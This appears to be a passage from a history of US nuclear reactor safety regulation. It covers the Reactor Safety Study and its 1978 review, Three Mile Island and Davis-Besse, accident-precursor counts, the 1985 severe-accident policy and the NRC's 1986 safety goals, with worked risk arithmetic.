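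These figures counted only deaths within roughly a year of the accident. In the summary's separate table of long-term effects, an accident with a one-in-a-million annual chance at a given reactor would cause about 170 additional cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. At that rate, there would be about 5,000 over thirty years. The summary's other figures imply fewer than ten early deaths at the same probability, so the graphs would have shown this as a very minor accident.

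The Reactor Safety Study explained in a footnote that it left out delayed effects to keep the comparison consistent, because it had no such data for hurricanes and plane crashes. This favored reactors, because much of the harm from radiation comes later. The comparison with meteorites also made the study's estimates seem more precise than they were. Astronomers and engineers can both calculate a probability of one in a million, but the probability of a reactor accident also depends on whether people maintain the reactor properly.

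The Reactor Safety Study team wrote that it had not judged whether the risk was acceptable, and that a broader part of society should decide. But readers who had just seen the risk from reactors ranked with the risk from meteorites might well have thought the question was settled.

### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for the NRC, wrote to the agency about his misgivings over the study, especially its executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member review group led by Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. It chose members with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, including Walter Loewenstein of EPRI, the utilities' research institute, and Frank von Hippel of Princeton.

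In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed the method but criticized how Rasmussen's team had used it. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but were certain that the error bounds were too narrow. Rasmussen's team had too little data for many failures, had not dealt adequately with failures with a common cause, and had sometimes invented statistical methods that were wrong.

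Some of the errors made the risk look larger than it was. The team had often made cautious assumptions, as regulators prefer, and had given little credit to operators' ability to improvise during an accident, as they had at Browns Ferry. Other errors made the risk look smaller, and the reviewers saw no way to determine whether the study overstated or understated it overall. They also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study had found.

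Lewis and colleagues thought that critics who wanted proof of completeness were asking for the impossible, because nobody can show mathematically that an event tree contains every possible accident. An analyst can only give reasonable assurance that the missing ones are small, and every result remains open to revision. Von Hippel went further in a footnote, doubting that analysts could use the method to show with high confidence that the core-melt rate was well below the limit set by experience. If he was right, PRA could not do the main thing the AEC had wanted from it in 1972.

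The reviewers also complained that calculations were very hard to follow through the report. This was a serious fault because there were too few accidents to test the results against, so readers had to rely on other experts to check the work. Critics had sent the team more than 1,800 pages of comments on its draft, and the reviewers found that the team had sometimes ignored or evaded good ones.

In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

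The industry answered that the risk was probably lower than the study had estimated. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* estimated that the study's mean result was too high by a factor of 12, and ruled out an underestimate of more than a factor of 4. The company had helped Rasmussen's team quantify its fault trees, so it was not disinterested. But it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which supports the Lewis group's main criticism. *WASH-1400*, a 1981 paper in *Nuclear Technology*, cites an EPRI report's milder conclusion that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated".

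The reviewers also criticized the NRC for not adjusting its research and regulation enough to reflect the study's best results, which identified small breaks, routine disturbances and human error as important causes of core melts. They recommended using PRA to set priorities for research and inspection, to review existing rules and to write new ones. They advised against using it to estimate absolute probabilities unless analysts had adequate data and could quantify the uncertainty.

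### What the Commission withdrew

On January 18, 1979, the NRC's commissioners accepted these findings. They withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary, said they no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents reliable, and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate.

The commissioners told the staff to keep using the parts of the study that had adequate data behind them, and they supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. The staff could compare designs or rank accident sequences, but could not use the study's event probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Staff who compared nuclear risks with other risks had to mention how uncertain the estimates were. The staff also had to send the Lewis report and the commissioners' statement with every new copy of the study.

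The distinction between ranking accidents and estimating their total frequency is sensible. If an analyst overlooks an accident, the estimated total will be too low, but a dangerous pair of valves that the analyst did find is still dangerous. An omission can also distort the rankings, because equipment can look unimportant when the analyst has left out the accident in which people would need it.

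Ten weeks after the statement, the accident at Three Mile Island combined a routine disturbance, a small leak and operator error. It made the study's ranking look much better than the priorities the Lewis group had criticized, though it did not confirm the figure of 1 in 20,000.

### Uncertainty and later use

The NRC updated and extended WASH-1400 in NUREG-1150, a study of five plants. It published a draft in April 1989 and the final version in 1990. This time, the commissioners asked for a peer review of the draft because they expected the results to influence their policy on severe accidents.

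Surry and Peach Bottom were among the five plants. Where experiments had not settled a question, such as how a containment would fail, the analysts asked panels of experts for a range of answers and carried the ranges through the calculation. They reported the results as distributions to show how widely the estimates varied. This addressed much of the Lewis group's complaint about hidden uncertainty, but not all of it, because experts cannot give a range for an accident that none of them has thought of.

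Analysts now routinely calculate a core damage frequency for individual plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year as a typical way of stating the result, and converts it to one accident every 26,316 years. The interval is easier to picture but also easier to misread, since a hundred such plants would have one accident about every 263 years. Its five digits come from the division and don't indicate how accurate the estimate is.

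In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA more widely in all regulatory matters, as far as the state of the art allowed. PRA was to complement deterministic analysis, not replace it. The agency had already used risk estimates to justify new requirements, including the equipment it ordered in 1984 to cope with failed emergency shutdowns.

The policy also helped companies that wanted fewer requirements. The NRC has used PRA to approve changes to individual plants' licensing terms and to concentrate its rules on the equipment and activities that most affect risk. Under a 2004 rule (10 CFR 50.69), a company can relax some special requirements for safety equipment if it shows that the equipment contributes little to safety.

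A PRA has to be more complete to justify removing a requirement than to justify adding one. An analyst can justify a new valve test by finding just one credible way for the valves to fail. Before dropping a test, the analyst has to be reasonably sure that it would not help in any important accident. That depends on the analysis being complete, which the Lewis group thought nobody could prove. This is a good reason to keep some layers of protection even when the calculated risk is very low.

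## Three Mile Island and the first rules for core melts

The core melt at Three Mile Island did not begin with a broken pipe, and the emergency pumps worked.

The accident at Unit 2 began before dawn on March 28, 1979, exactly one year after the reactor first started up. The plant lost its main feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor through the steam generators. Such losses happened about three times a year at a typical pressurized-water reactor.

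### A small leak and a full gauge

As the reactor heated up, the pressure rose and opened a relief valve on top of the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant from boiling. The control rods dropped and the pressure fell, but the valve stuck open. A light on the control panel went out because the valve was no longer receiving power, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut.

The operators had no gauge for the water around the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer. With the valve open, the falling pressure let water boil elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The gauge read high while the reactor was losing coolant. The emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators cut back their flow, as the procedures called for when the level was high. In the first 100 minutes the plant lost about 32,000 gallons, more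 than a third of its coolant. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and about half the fuel melted.

The accident at Three Mile Island was a small loss of coolant. According to the NRC's history of severe-accident regulation, its consequences should have been no worse than those in the analysis of a large break. That was true of the equipment, but the analysis assumed that nobody would turn the pumps down. The containment held, and little radioactive material reached the public.

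### The inquiries

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 report called for continuing studies of the probabilities and consequences of accidents, including meltdowns, and for emergency plans based on the kinds of accidents that could happen at each plant. The commission considered it intolerable that on the first day the people in charge had worked in conditions nobody understood, regardless of how close the plant had come to a large release.

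In January 1980, the NRC's own inquiry, led by the attorney Mitchell Rogovin, concluded that reviewing designs against a fixed set of "stylized" design-basis accidents was no longer sufficient. It found that the set omitted some important accidents, that the NRC did not class some key systems as safety equipment, and that its reviewers had paid far too little attention to operators.

The ACRS worried that the agency would prepare only for a repeat of Three Mile Island. In December 1979 it asked the agency to consider other likely causes of accidents, including earthquakes. It also asked whether a large release from one reactor would prevent workers from keeping neighboring reactors safely shut down.

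### Davis-Besse, 1977

Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had faced the first part of this accident eighteen months earlier. The NRC's data sheet on the event, *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, gives the sequence. On September 24, 1977, a false signal closed a feedwater valve. The relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Within six minutes the coolant had reached its boiling point, and the pressurizer level rose to its maximum.

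These operators also cut back emergency cooling. After about 25 minutes, one of them realized that the relief valve was open, then closed a block valve in the same line. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, so it had much less decay heat than Three Mile Island would have, and the core survived. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, later wrote about both events in an article whose title, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, puts the blame on the training.

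The plant's owner installed a relay that had been missing from the valve's control circuit, monitored the system for false signals and planned more alarms. None of the corrections on the data sheet dealt with the misleading water level. A relief valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island 2 in March 1978, one day after the reactor first started up.

### How likely the accident had looked

In July 1979, Representative Udall asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) what probability the Reactor Safety Study's methods would have given the Davis-Besse event before it happened. In its reply, the committee warned that such a probability is ill-defined, because it depends on which other sequences the analyst groups with the one that happened (ACRS 1980). The committee invited several organizations to try the calculation, but none did, and three of its own research fellows attempted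 it instead.

The study's event trees gave them meaningless results. Those trees represented a Westinghouse plant, whereas at Babcock & Wilcox plants any loss of feedwater opened the relief valve, even if the backup feedwater worked. The fellows drew a new tree and used the study's failure rates:

| Step | Davis-Besse | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of feedwater per reactor-year | 3 | 3 |
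| Relief valve sticks open | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Nobody has already blocked off the valve | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Operators cut back emergency cooling | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Operators then close the block valve, or fail to | 0.999 | 0.125 |
| Frequency per reactor-year | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The figure for Three Mile Island is three times the study's estimate for all core melts combined. An analyst with the right tree could have identified the accident beforehand as a serious possibility.

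The operator figures are doubtful, though. The 0.027 is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, a 30 percent chance of error for each of three people, and the 0.125 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5. Multiplying this way assumes that three people reading the same gauge and following the same procedure err independently. If they err together, the factors become 0.3 and 0.5, and the frequency rises to about 7 in 1,000. Similarly, the French utility Électricité de France put its estimate for the accident at about 3 in 10 million, but as high as 6 in 1,000 when operator errors linked the failures. The fellows were also unsure whether cutting back the water counted as an error, because the procedure called for it.

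### Counting precursors

The Lewis group had recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyze events like the one at Davis-Besse as they occurred. The agency ordered the work in June 1979. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, started from about 19,400 event reports that utilities had filed between 1969 and 1979. They reviewed 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, real events that completed part of the path to a severe accident.

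For each precursor, they estimated the chance that the rest of the path would have followed. If something had already gone wrong, such as a loss of feedwater, they used an event tree to calculate how likely the remaining safety systems were to fail. If a safety system had failed when the plant didn't need it, they estimated how likely the plant was to need it before someone fixed it.

In an example with invented numbers, a plant loses its main feedwater three times a year, and its backup feedwater is out of order for half a month. The plant can expect 3/24, or 0.125, losses of main feedwater in that half month. If the last remaining way to cool the core fails once in 100 tries, the chance of core damage is 0.125 × 0.01, or 1 in 800. Minarick and Kukielka classed an event as significant if this chance was at least 1 in 1,000. They found 52 such events.

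They combined these chances into an average of 1.7 to 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of seventy reactors would have one every three to eight years. The estimate was at least thirty times the Reactor Safety Study's figure, although the study counted only core melts. About half of the new estimate came from Three Mile Island. The next largest contributions came from the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California.

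Most of the individual failure rates were within a factor of ten of the Reactor Safety Study's. Robert Minogue, the NRC's head of research, attributed the difference in the totals largely to common-cause failures and subtle interactions that risk assessments could not yet represent.

In September 1982 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities had set up after the accident, replied that the estimate was thirty times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue 1983) summarizes its reasons. INPO objected, fairly, that the event trees did not represent the plants' actual equipment and gave operators too little credit for improvising. It also counted reactor-years up to 1982 without adding any precursors from after 1979, which would lower any rate. Finally, it assumed that repairs since the accidents had worked, much as EPRI had done with the faulty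 relays at Kahl.

After the reviews, the contractors lowered their estimate only to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000. The published PRAs averaged about 0.3 per 1,000. Minogue considered the two results consistent if he left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, assuming the fixes had been effective. But those three events were the best evidence that the PRAs were missing something.

Minogue called the overall frequency the study's least reliable result, because each step from a real failure toward a hypothetical melt relies more on calculation. He trusted the list of important events most. But the 1977 Davis-Besse event is near the bottom of that list of 52, so analysts ranking events this way in 1978 would have had many others to look at first. The partly failed shutdown at Browns Ferry in 1980 scored about 3 in 10,000, too low for the next list of the most serious events.

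The 1980–1981 volume of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* found a lower frequency than in the 1970s, although some of the decreases in failure rates might have been due to chance. The 1984 volume describes 48 events. NRC analysts now use a computer risk model of the particular plant instead of a generic event tree. They count an event as a precursor if it carried at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of core damage, and the threshold for a significant precursor is still 1 in 1,000.

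### Hydrogen and evacuation

The NRC paused reactor licensing after the accident and wrote an action plan for the industry. It approved 132 types of action, including 39 changes to equipment and 62 analyses and reports, with an average of 90 actions per plant. The ACRS had complained that the draft plan covered so much that it diluted the most important items.

Two new rules dealt with what happens once a core is badly damaged. The first concerned hydrogen from the fuel cladding. A melting core can produce far more hydrogen than the 1974 cooling rule allowed. At Three Mile Island, hydrogen burned inside the containment on the first afternoon of the accident.

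The NRC's remedy depended on the type of containment. General Electric's Mark I and Mark II containments had to be filled with inert gas so that hydrogen could not burn. Its larger Mark III design, and Westinghouse containments that use ice to condense steam, received igniters to burn off the hydrogen before much could collect. The NRC exempted large dry containments because their large volume of air would dilute the hydrogen. Igniters need electricity, and the NRC later recognized that if a plant lost power during a core melt, hydrogen could build up and explode when the power came back.

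The second rule concerned emergency plans. The AEC had required plans since 1970, but in 1975 the ACRS found that nobody had developed an adequate range of accidents to plan for. The next year, state radiation officials asked the NRC to specify the most severe accident they should prepare for. In December 1978, a task force from the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency instead recommended planning for a range of releases, including the Reactor Safety Study's worst categories. This avoided the AEC's old problem of deciding which single accident was credible.

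The Three Mile Island accident led the NRC to make these plans a condition of operating. Under its 1980 rule, no new plant could get an operating license without a satisfactory emergency plan, and existing plants had until April 1981 to develop one.

### Withdrawing the 1980 notice

On October 2, 1980, the NRC gave notice that it might bring core melts into the design basis. It asked how far designers should have to prepare plants for accidents worse than those they already analyzed. The industry organized a research program to support its own case.

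The Commission withdrew the notice in August 1985. Its *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985) concluded that existing plants posed "no undue risk" and needed no general rule on severe accidents. Utilities had finished about 90 percent of the approved changes at operating reactors. Risk assessments of individual plants had found many worthwhile refinements but no need for major design changes. The Commission also wanted to avoid delaying plants under construction and to make regulation more predictable.

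Chairman Nunzio Palladino gave the numbers behind the decision. He put severe core damage at about 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. Only some of those accidents would become large core melts, and at most about 1 in 10 of those melts would release a lot of radioactive material. At virtually every plant, a large release would have a 1 in 10 chance of causing any early deaths. Multiplying these figures gives less than one accident with early deaths per million reactor-years. This leaves out later cancers, as do the Reactor Safety Study's famous comparisons.

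Commissioner James Asselstine dissented. He wrote that the 1 in 10,000 was a median and that typical estimates for one plant ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. He roughly calculated a 0.1 to 20 percent chance that a US reactor accident would give people lethal doses by 2000. A hundred reactors would run for 1,500 reactor-years in that time, so Palladino's figure implies a 14 percent chance of at least one more accident with severe core damage, and Asselstine's range implies a chance of 1.5 to 78 percent.

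Palladino answered that nobody could state the uncertainty exactly without data from many more accidents, and that demanding this was a fallacy. He was right about the statistics, but the law requires reasonable assurance as well as low risk, and a regulator who cannot say how uncertain an estimate is will struggle to say how much assurance it gives. Asselstine quoted the NRC's chief safety officer, Harold Denton, who had written that the level of assurance was "no less important than the estimated level of risk itself".

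Asselstine also had a recent example in another serious event at Davis-Besse on June 9, 1985, seven weeks before the Commission signed the statement. Denton wrote afterward that the event illustrated how equipment in real plants could become less reliable than the risk estimates assumed.

### Searching plant by plant

The Commission replaced the proposed rule with a search for weak points at each plant. In November 1988, it asked every company to carry out an individual plant examination and report any vulnerability to severe accidents. It received 75 examinations covering 108 reactors. They dealt with accidents that began inside the plant at full power, including internal floods but not fires. A second request in 1991 added fires, earthquakes, high winds and external floods, and led to 70 more reports.

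There was a good argument for this approach. Earlier PRAs had each found weaknesses specific to one plant that a single rule for all plants could easily have missed, and the owners had usually been able to fix them cheaply. The NRC also knew too little about melted cores to write sound design limits. Asselstine himself complained that the agency's costly research program was still producing data only from small-scale tests. But this lack of knowledge also made it harder to justify declaring the existing plants safe enough.

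Companies had to look for vulnerabilities, but they did not automatically have to fix them. For example, the NRC identified several changes that could substantially improve General Electric's Mark I containment, but left most of them for the companies to evaluate in their examinations. The exception was a hardened vent, a strong pipe for releasing pressure before the containment fails. In 1989, the NRC offered to approve vents for companies that volunteered to install them, and said it would do a backfit analysis for the others.

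The Commission was stricter about new designs. Under the 1985 statement, an applicant had to complete a PRA, consider the weaknesses it exposed, and resolve the outstanding safety issues that applied to the design. The NRC's *New Reactors*, an agency brochure, explains that a 1989 licensing rule made these criteria binding. Applicants must also analyze the features that would prevent or limit particular kinds of severe accident. The 1989 rule partly met Asselstine's objection that the policy statement only urged designers to make safer plants, but it did not apply to the hundred or so plants already built.

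### What "no undue risk" meant in practice

Because the Commission had found that those plants posed no undue risk, it considered them adequately safe, and further protection against core melts had to pass the backfit cost test. According to Asselstine, the Commission would count a change as a substantial improvement only if it cut the calculated risk of a core melt by at least half. If a plant had ten equally serious weaknesses, fixing any one would cut the risk by only a tenth and fail the test.

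The policy statement also barred opponents of a plant from using the plant's safety hearing to argue for severe-accident measures beyond the existing requirements. Opponents had more success under environmental law. In 1989, in a case about the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, a federal appeals court ruled that the policy statement did not excuse the NRC from considering design changes that would limit severe accidents. The NRC had to consider such changes before licensing a plant, but the ruling did not oblige it to require them.

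The NRC's staff believed that severe accidents were the main radiation risk to the public from nuclear plants. Existing plants still had few binding requirements for coping with them, apart from the rules on hydrogen and emergency plans. The commissioners had judged the risk acceptable while their numerical safety goals were still provisional, and Asselstine complained that they never said how much risk they were accepting.

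## The safety goals of 1986

In August 1986, a year after Asselstine's complaint, the NRC published a policy on how much risk a nuclear plant should add to people's lives. The policy stated its goals in words and supported them with two numbers. Both major inquiries into Three Mile Island had urged the NRC to explain what it considered safe enough, and it took nearly seven years to do so.

### The committee's first proposal

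The ACRS produced the first set of trial goals in October 1980. For each risk, it proposed a numerical upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower number that plants should aim for. Plants would have to reduce risk further wherever the improvement was worth its cost.

The committee based its proposed limits on a comparison with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little over a year's output from a large plant. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, and preferably fewer than 2. The upper limit matched the lowest estimate for coal. The limits for early deaths were one-fifth as high.

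The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. It raised the number of early deaths in each accident to the power 1.2, so one accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents that killed one person each would count as 1,000. It tentatively proposed spending up to $5 million to avert a weighted early death and up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death. The exponent was a judgment about society's preferences that engineers had no special authority to make, although people do seem to mind deaths in one disaster more than the same number of scattered deaths.

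A separate limit covered the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted. The committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that melting was much rarer than once in 10,000 reactor-years, because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures were hard to analyze. It therefore wanted each plant to be good at both preventing a core melt and containing one.

The NRC's history of the safety goals describes the industry's own ideas. The Atomic Industrial Forum proposed that a plant should add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the annual risk of death of the most exposed person nearby. Chauncey Starr of EPRI thought regulators could rely heavily on owners' fear of losing an expensive plant, which might be a stricter constraint than public safety. He recognized that this fear would not be enough for equipment that protects the neighbors but not the investment, such as the containment,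 so the NRC would still have to require such equipment. Three Mile Island counts against his argument, since its owner had the same incentive and still lost the reactor.

### What the Commission dropped

After two public workshops in 1981, the Commission published draft goals in 1982 and a revised version in March 1983, which it tried out for two years. During the trial, the staff could not use the goals in licensing, and opponents of a plant could not argue about them at hearings.

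| | ACRS, 1980 | Trial version, 1983 | Final policy, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | An upper limit and a lower goal | A single level | A single level |
| Cancer deaths | Limits for individuals and for total deaths | Average risk within 50 miles | Average risk within 10 miles |
| Extra weight for mass casualties | Yes | No | No |
| Core melts per reactor-year | Goal of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | No number |
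| Large release | Limit on its chance after a melt | No number | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year, for further study |
| Value of added safety | $1 million or $5 million per death averted | $1,000 per person-rem averted | No number |

A person-rem is one rem of radiation dose to one person, so if 1,000 people each receive a tenth of a rem, their combined dose is 100 person-rem. The Atomic Industrial Forum had proposed $100 per person-rem, which it equated with $1 million per life saved. By the same conversion, the Commission's trial figure came to $10 million per life.

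The staff evaluated the trial goals by checking whether they would have changed a few earlier decisions, and found that they mostly would not have. It conceded that this result depended on how it applied the goals, how it treated the uncertainties and which other factors it considered. Because the staff had so much freedom in these choices, agreement with earlier decisions was a weak test of the goals, as it had been for the siting distances of 1962.

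By early 1986 the staff did not want the health objectives to appear in the policy as separate statements of what the Commission expected. The ACRS insisted on including them and kept asking for numbers on core melts and containment. It also worried that cost-benefit calculations would become the main factor in safety decisions.

The final policy was looser about core melts. The Commission would pursue a program aimed at "reasonable assurance" that no severe core damage accident would happen at a US plant. At the rate the Commission had just removed, 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, a hundred reactors running for forty years would have a one-in-three chance of at least one such accident.

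Asselstine and another commissioner, Frederick Bernthal, supported the policy but published separate views saying it left too much out. Asselstine wanted containments to fail in fewer than 1 in 100 severe core damage accidents. Since the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the industry had been telling the public that American containments made such a disaster unlikely, and Asselstine thought the industry should commit to a level of containment performance. Bernthal wanted the country to expect severe core damage no more than once in 100 years, and an accident with substantial damage outside the plant no more than once in 1,000. For a hundred reactors, his figures come to 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The NRC staff adopted nearly the same numbers a decade later.

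### The health objectives

The Commission's first goal is that nuclear plants should expose individuals to "no significant additional risk to life and health." Its other goal is that the risk to society from nuclear plants should be comparable to or lower than the risk from other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

The quantitative health objectives give these goals numbers. For an average person living within a mile of the plant boundary, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. With rounded US death rates, the arithmetic is:

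| | Background risk per person per year | Multiplied by 0.1% | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early death | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 2 million |
| Fatal cancer | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 500,000 |

The Commission chose 0.1 percent because it thought people living next to a plant with such a small added risk would have no special reason to worry. It added that exceeding the figure would not necessarily make the risk significant. Because the limit is set as a share of other risks, the permitted risk from reactors would, oddly, rise if roads became more dangerous.

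Suppose that 200,000 people live within 10 miles of a plant and about 400 of them die of cancer each year. The cancer objective allows the plant to add 0.4 deaths a year, or 16 over forty years of operation. Counting deaths could not show whether the plant met this objective, because the annual total varies by about 20 in either direction by chance alone. The objective is therefore useful only for comparison with a calculated risk.

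A plant with 20,000 neighbors could add only 1.6 deaths in the same forty years. Both plants would meet the objective exactly, though one would kill ten times as many people. The ACRS pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective does not depend on how many people are at risk, so it limits individual risk, even though the Commission used it to support a goal for society. In *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Callan (1998), the NRC's executive director for operations, noted another inconsistency. When his staff weighed the costs and benefits of new rules, it added up the risk to everyone within 50 miles of a plant.

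Reducing the radius from 50 miles to 10 made the objective stricter in one way, because a 50-mile circle has 25 times the area and the many people living far from the plant would have lowered the average risk. But the smaller radius also excluded people living between 10 and 50 miles away from the calculation.

### From health risks to plant measures

To compare a plant with the health objectives, an analyst has to trace an accident from the first failure to the resulting cancers, accounting for weather and evacuation. The ACRS wrote in 1996 that this was impractical as a routine test for individual plants. It preferred two measures that depend mostly on the plant itself.

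Core damage frequency was the obvious measure. The other was the frequency of large early releases, a term that EPRI introduced in a 1995 guide for utilities. The NRC staff defined such a release as one that escapes the containment, with nothing to reduce it, before people nearby can evacuate, and could therefore cause early deaths. The staff settled on guidelines of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for large early releases.

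NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007), which explored new rules for future plants, took the health objectives as the minimum level of safety. The link between those objectives and the plant measures needs one more number for each, the chance that the release kills a given person nearby. The usual derivation takes these chances from the results for Surry in NUREG-1150, the NRC's study of five plants:

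1. In a large early release, an average person within a mile has about a 3 percent chance of early death. If such a release happens 10⁻⁵ times a year, that person's annual risk is 10⁻⁵ × 0.03 = 3 × 10⁻⁷. The objective is 5 × 10⁻⁷.
2. After core damage with the containment open, an average person within 10 miles has about a 0.4 percent chance of fatal cancer. If core damage happens 10⁻⁴ times a year and the containment fails every time, the annual risk is 10⁻⁴ × 0.004 = 4 × 10⁻⁷. The objective is 2 × 10⁻⁶.

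A plant that meets the early-release guideline therefore meets the early-death objective by a small margin, at least if its site and evacuation plan resemble those in the Surry analysis. The core damage guideline is five times stricter than the cancer objective requires, even if the containment provides no protection.

A good containment makes the gap much wider. If only 1 core-damaging accident in 100 led to a large early release, a plant could have such an accident once in 1,000 reactor-years and still keep the frequency of large early releases at 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The ACRS made this point in 1996, warning that the health objectives alone might permit core damage frequencies above 10⁻³ per reactor-year. In a fleet of a hundred reactors, that would mean core damage more than once every ten years on average.

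The ACRS and the Atomic Industrial Forum had both proposed the figure of 10⁻⁴ before the health objectives existed, so it did not come from them. The Forum argued that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island should happen only once in several decades, partly because they frighten people and cost a lot of money. That seems a good reason to prevent core melts, but the argument is about how often to tolerate accidents, and deriving the figure from cancer risk makes it look more technical than it was.

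The ACRS wanted the Commission to make 10⁻⁴ a fundamental goal, equal to the health objectives. NRC chairman Shirley Jackson wrote in a 1997 memo that the agency already treated the number as a fundamental goal in practice, and that it expressed the idea of defense in depth. But she also wrote that several operating plants did not meet it by their operators' own calculations, and that it was harder to justify in terms of harm to society. Industry representatives later argued that the change would create a new and much more conservative goal, and the Commission never made the change.

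### The large release that nobody could define

In the final policy, the Commission also proposed for further study a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The ACRS had suggested such a guideline in April 1986, eleven days before Chernobyl, but neither it nor the Commission defined a large release.

In 1989 the staff proposed to count any release that could cause one early death outside the plant. The Commission accepted in 1990 that a frequency of 10⁻⁶ would be stricter than the health objectives, but thought the difference was within a factor of ten. It asked for a definition based on the amount of radioactive material, so that a plant's result would not depend on its location. It had also noticed that the staff sometimes took "credible", the old word from the siting rule, to mean a probability lower than one in a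 million.

The staff then calculated what different releases would do at a representative site. In May 1993 it reported that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. In a hypothetical case, a release meets the definition if it kills at least one person, and 1,000 people live within a mile. A release just large enough to kill one of them gives the average person a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If such releases occur at a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year, the average person's annual risk is 10⁻⁹, which is 1/500 of what the early-death objective allows.

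The ACRS agreed that the effort should stop. A definition that matched the health objectives would be redundant, and any other would in effect replace them. The Commission ended the work in June 1993. The staff instead used a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ and a 1 in 10 chance that the containment would then fail, which together give a frequency of 10⁻⁵.

This relaxed the goal by a factor of ten, since the Commission had first hoped to keep the frequency of large releases below 10⁻⁶. But "large release" had never been defined, so nobody knew how strict the original goal was. In 2000 the staff recommended deleting the 10⁻⁶ figure from the policy and making other updates. The Commission initially agreed, but in 2001 it declined to issue the revised statement and asked for a more significant revision later. As of August 2025 the 1986 text, including the figure, had not changed.

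### Goals that do not license plants

The Commission did not intend the goals to replace its regulations or to be the only basis for licensing a plant. In 1990 it said it was keeping the goals separate from "adequate protection" because it decided adequate protection plant by plant, whereas the goals applied more generally, and because risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. A sample of plants appeared to be safer than the health objectives required, but the Commission would not say whether this meant its rules were too strict.

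The ACRS wanted the regulations tied more closely to the safety goals. In 1989 it agreed that a plant should normally prove its safety by complying with the regulations. But it thought the Commission should judge the regulations inadequate if the plants built under them, taken as a group, did not meet the goals. The staff, by contrast, regarded the goals as something to strive for but not necessarily reach.

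The committee's version had a clear advantage, because an opponent of a plant generally cannot challenge the regulations in a licensing case, so somebody has to check the regulations against a separate standard. The Commission told its staff to consider the goals when writing new rules, but it saw no need to define adequate protection or to connect it directly with the goals. The Commission could therefore decide that the rules were adequate even if the plants as a group missed the goals.

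In 1998 the committee returned to its idea of pairing an upper limit with a goal. Above the limit, the NRC would act immediately. Between the limit and the goal, it would weigh costs and benefits, and below the goal it would leave the plant alone. William Travers, Callan's successor, replied for the staff in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000). He argued that the backfit rule already had this structure, because the Commission must order changes needed for adequate protection, may order others that are worth their cost, and may not order the rest.

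The comparison is accurate except that the backfit rule sets no numerical upper limit on risk. Travers replied that adequate protection also depends on design, maintenance, quality control and compliance, which a risk estimate does not fully capture. Events at Salem and Davis-Besse support him. But the committee had proposed only that a very high estimate should trigger action, not that a low one should prove a plant safe, and his reply is much less convincing against that proposal.

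The Commission has continued to resist using the health objectives as a legal test. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) describes how the staff tried to require applicants to meet the objectives under a proposed licensing rule for advanced reactors. White's organization, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, had opposed the requirement. The commissioners rejected it and told the staff to let applicants propose their own measures of overall risk.

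### Screening backfits

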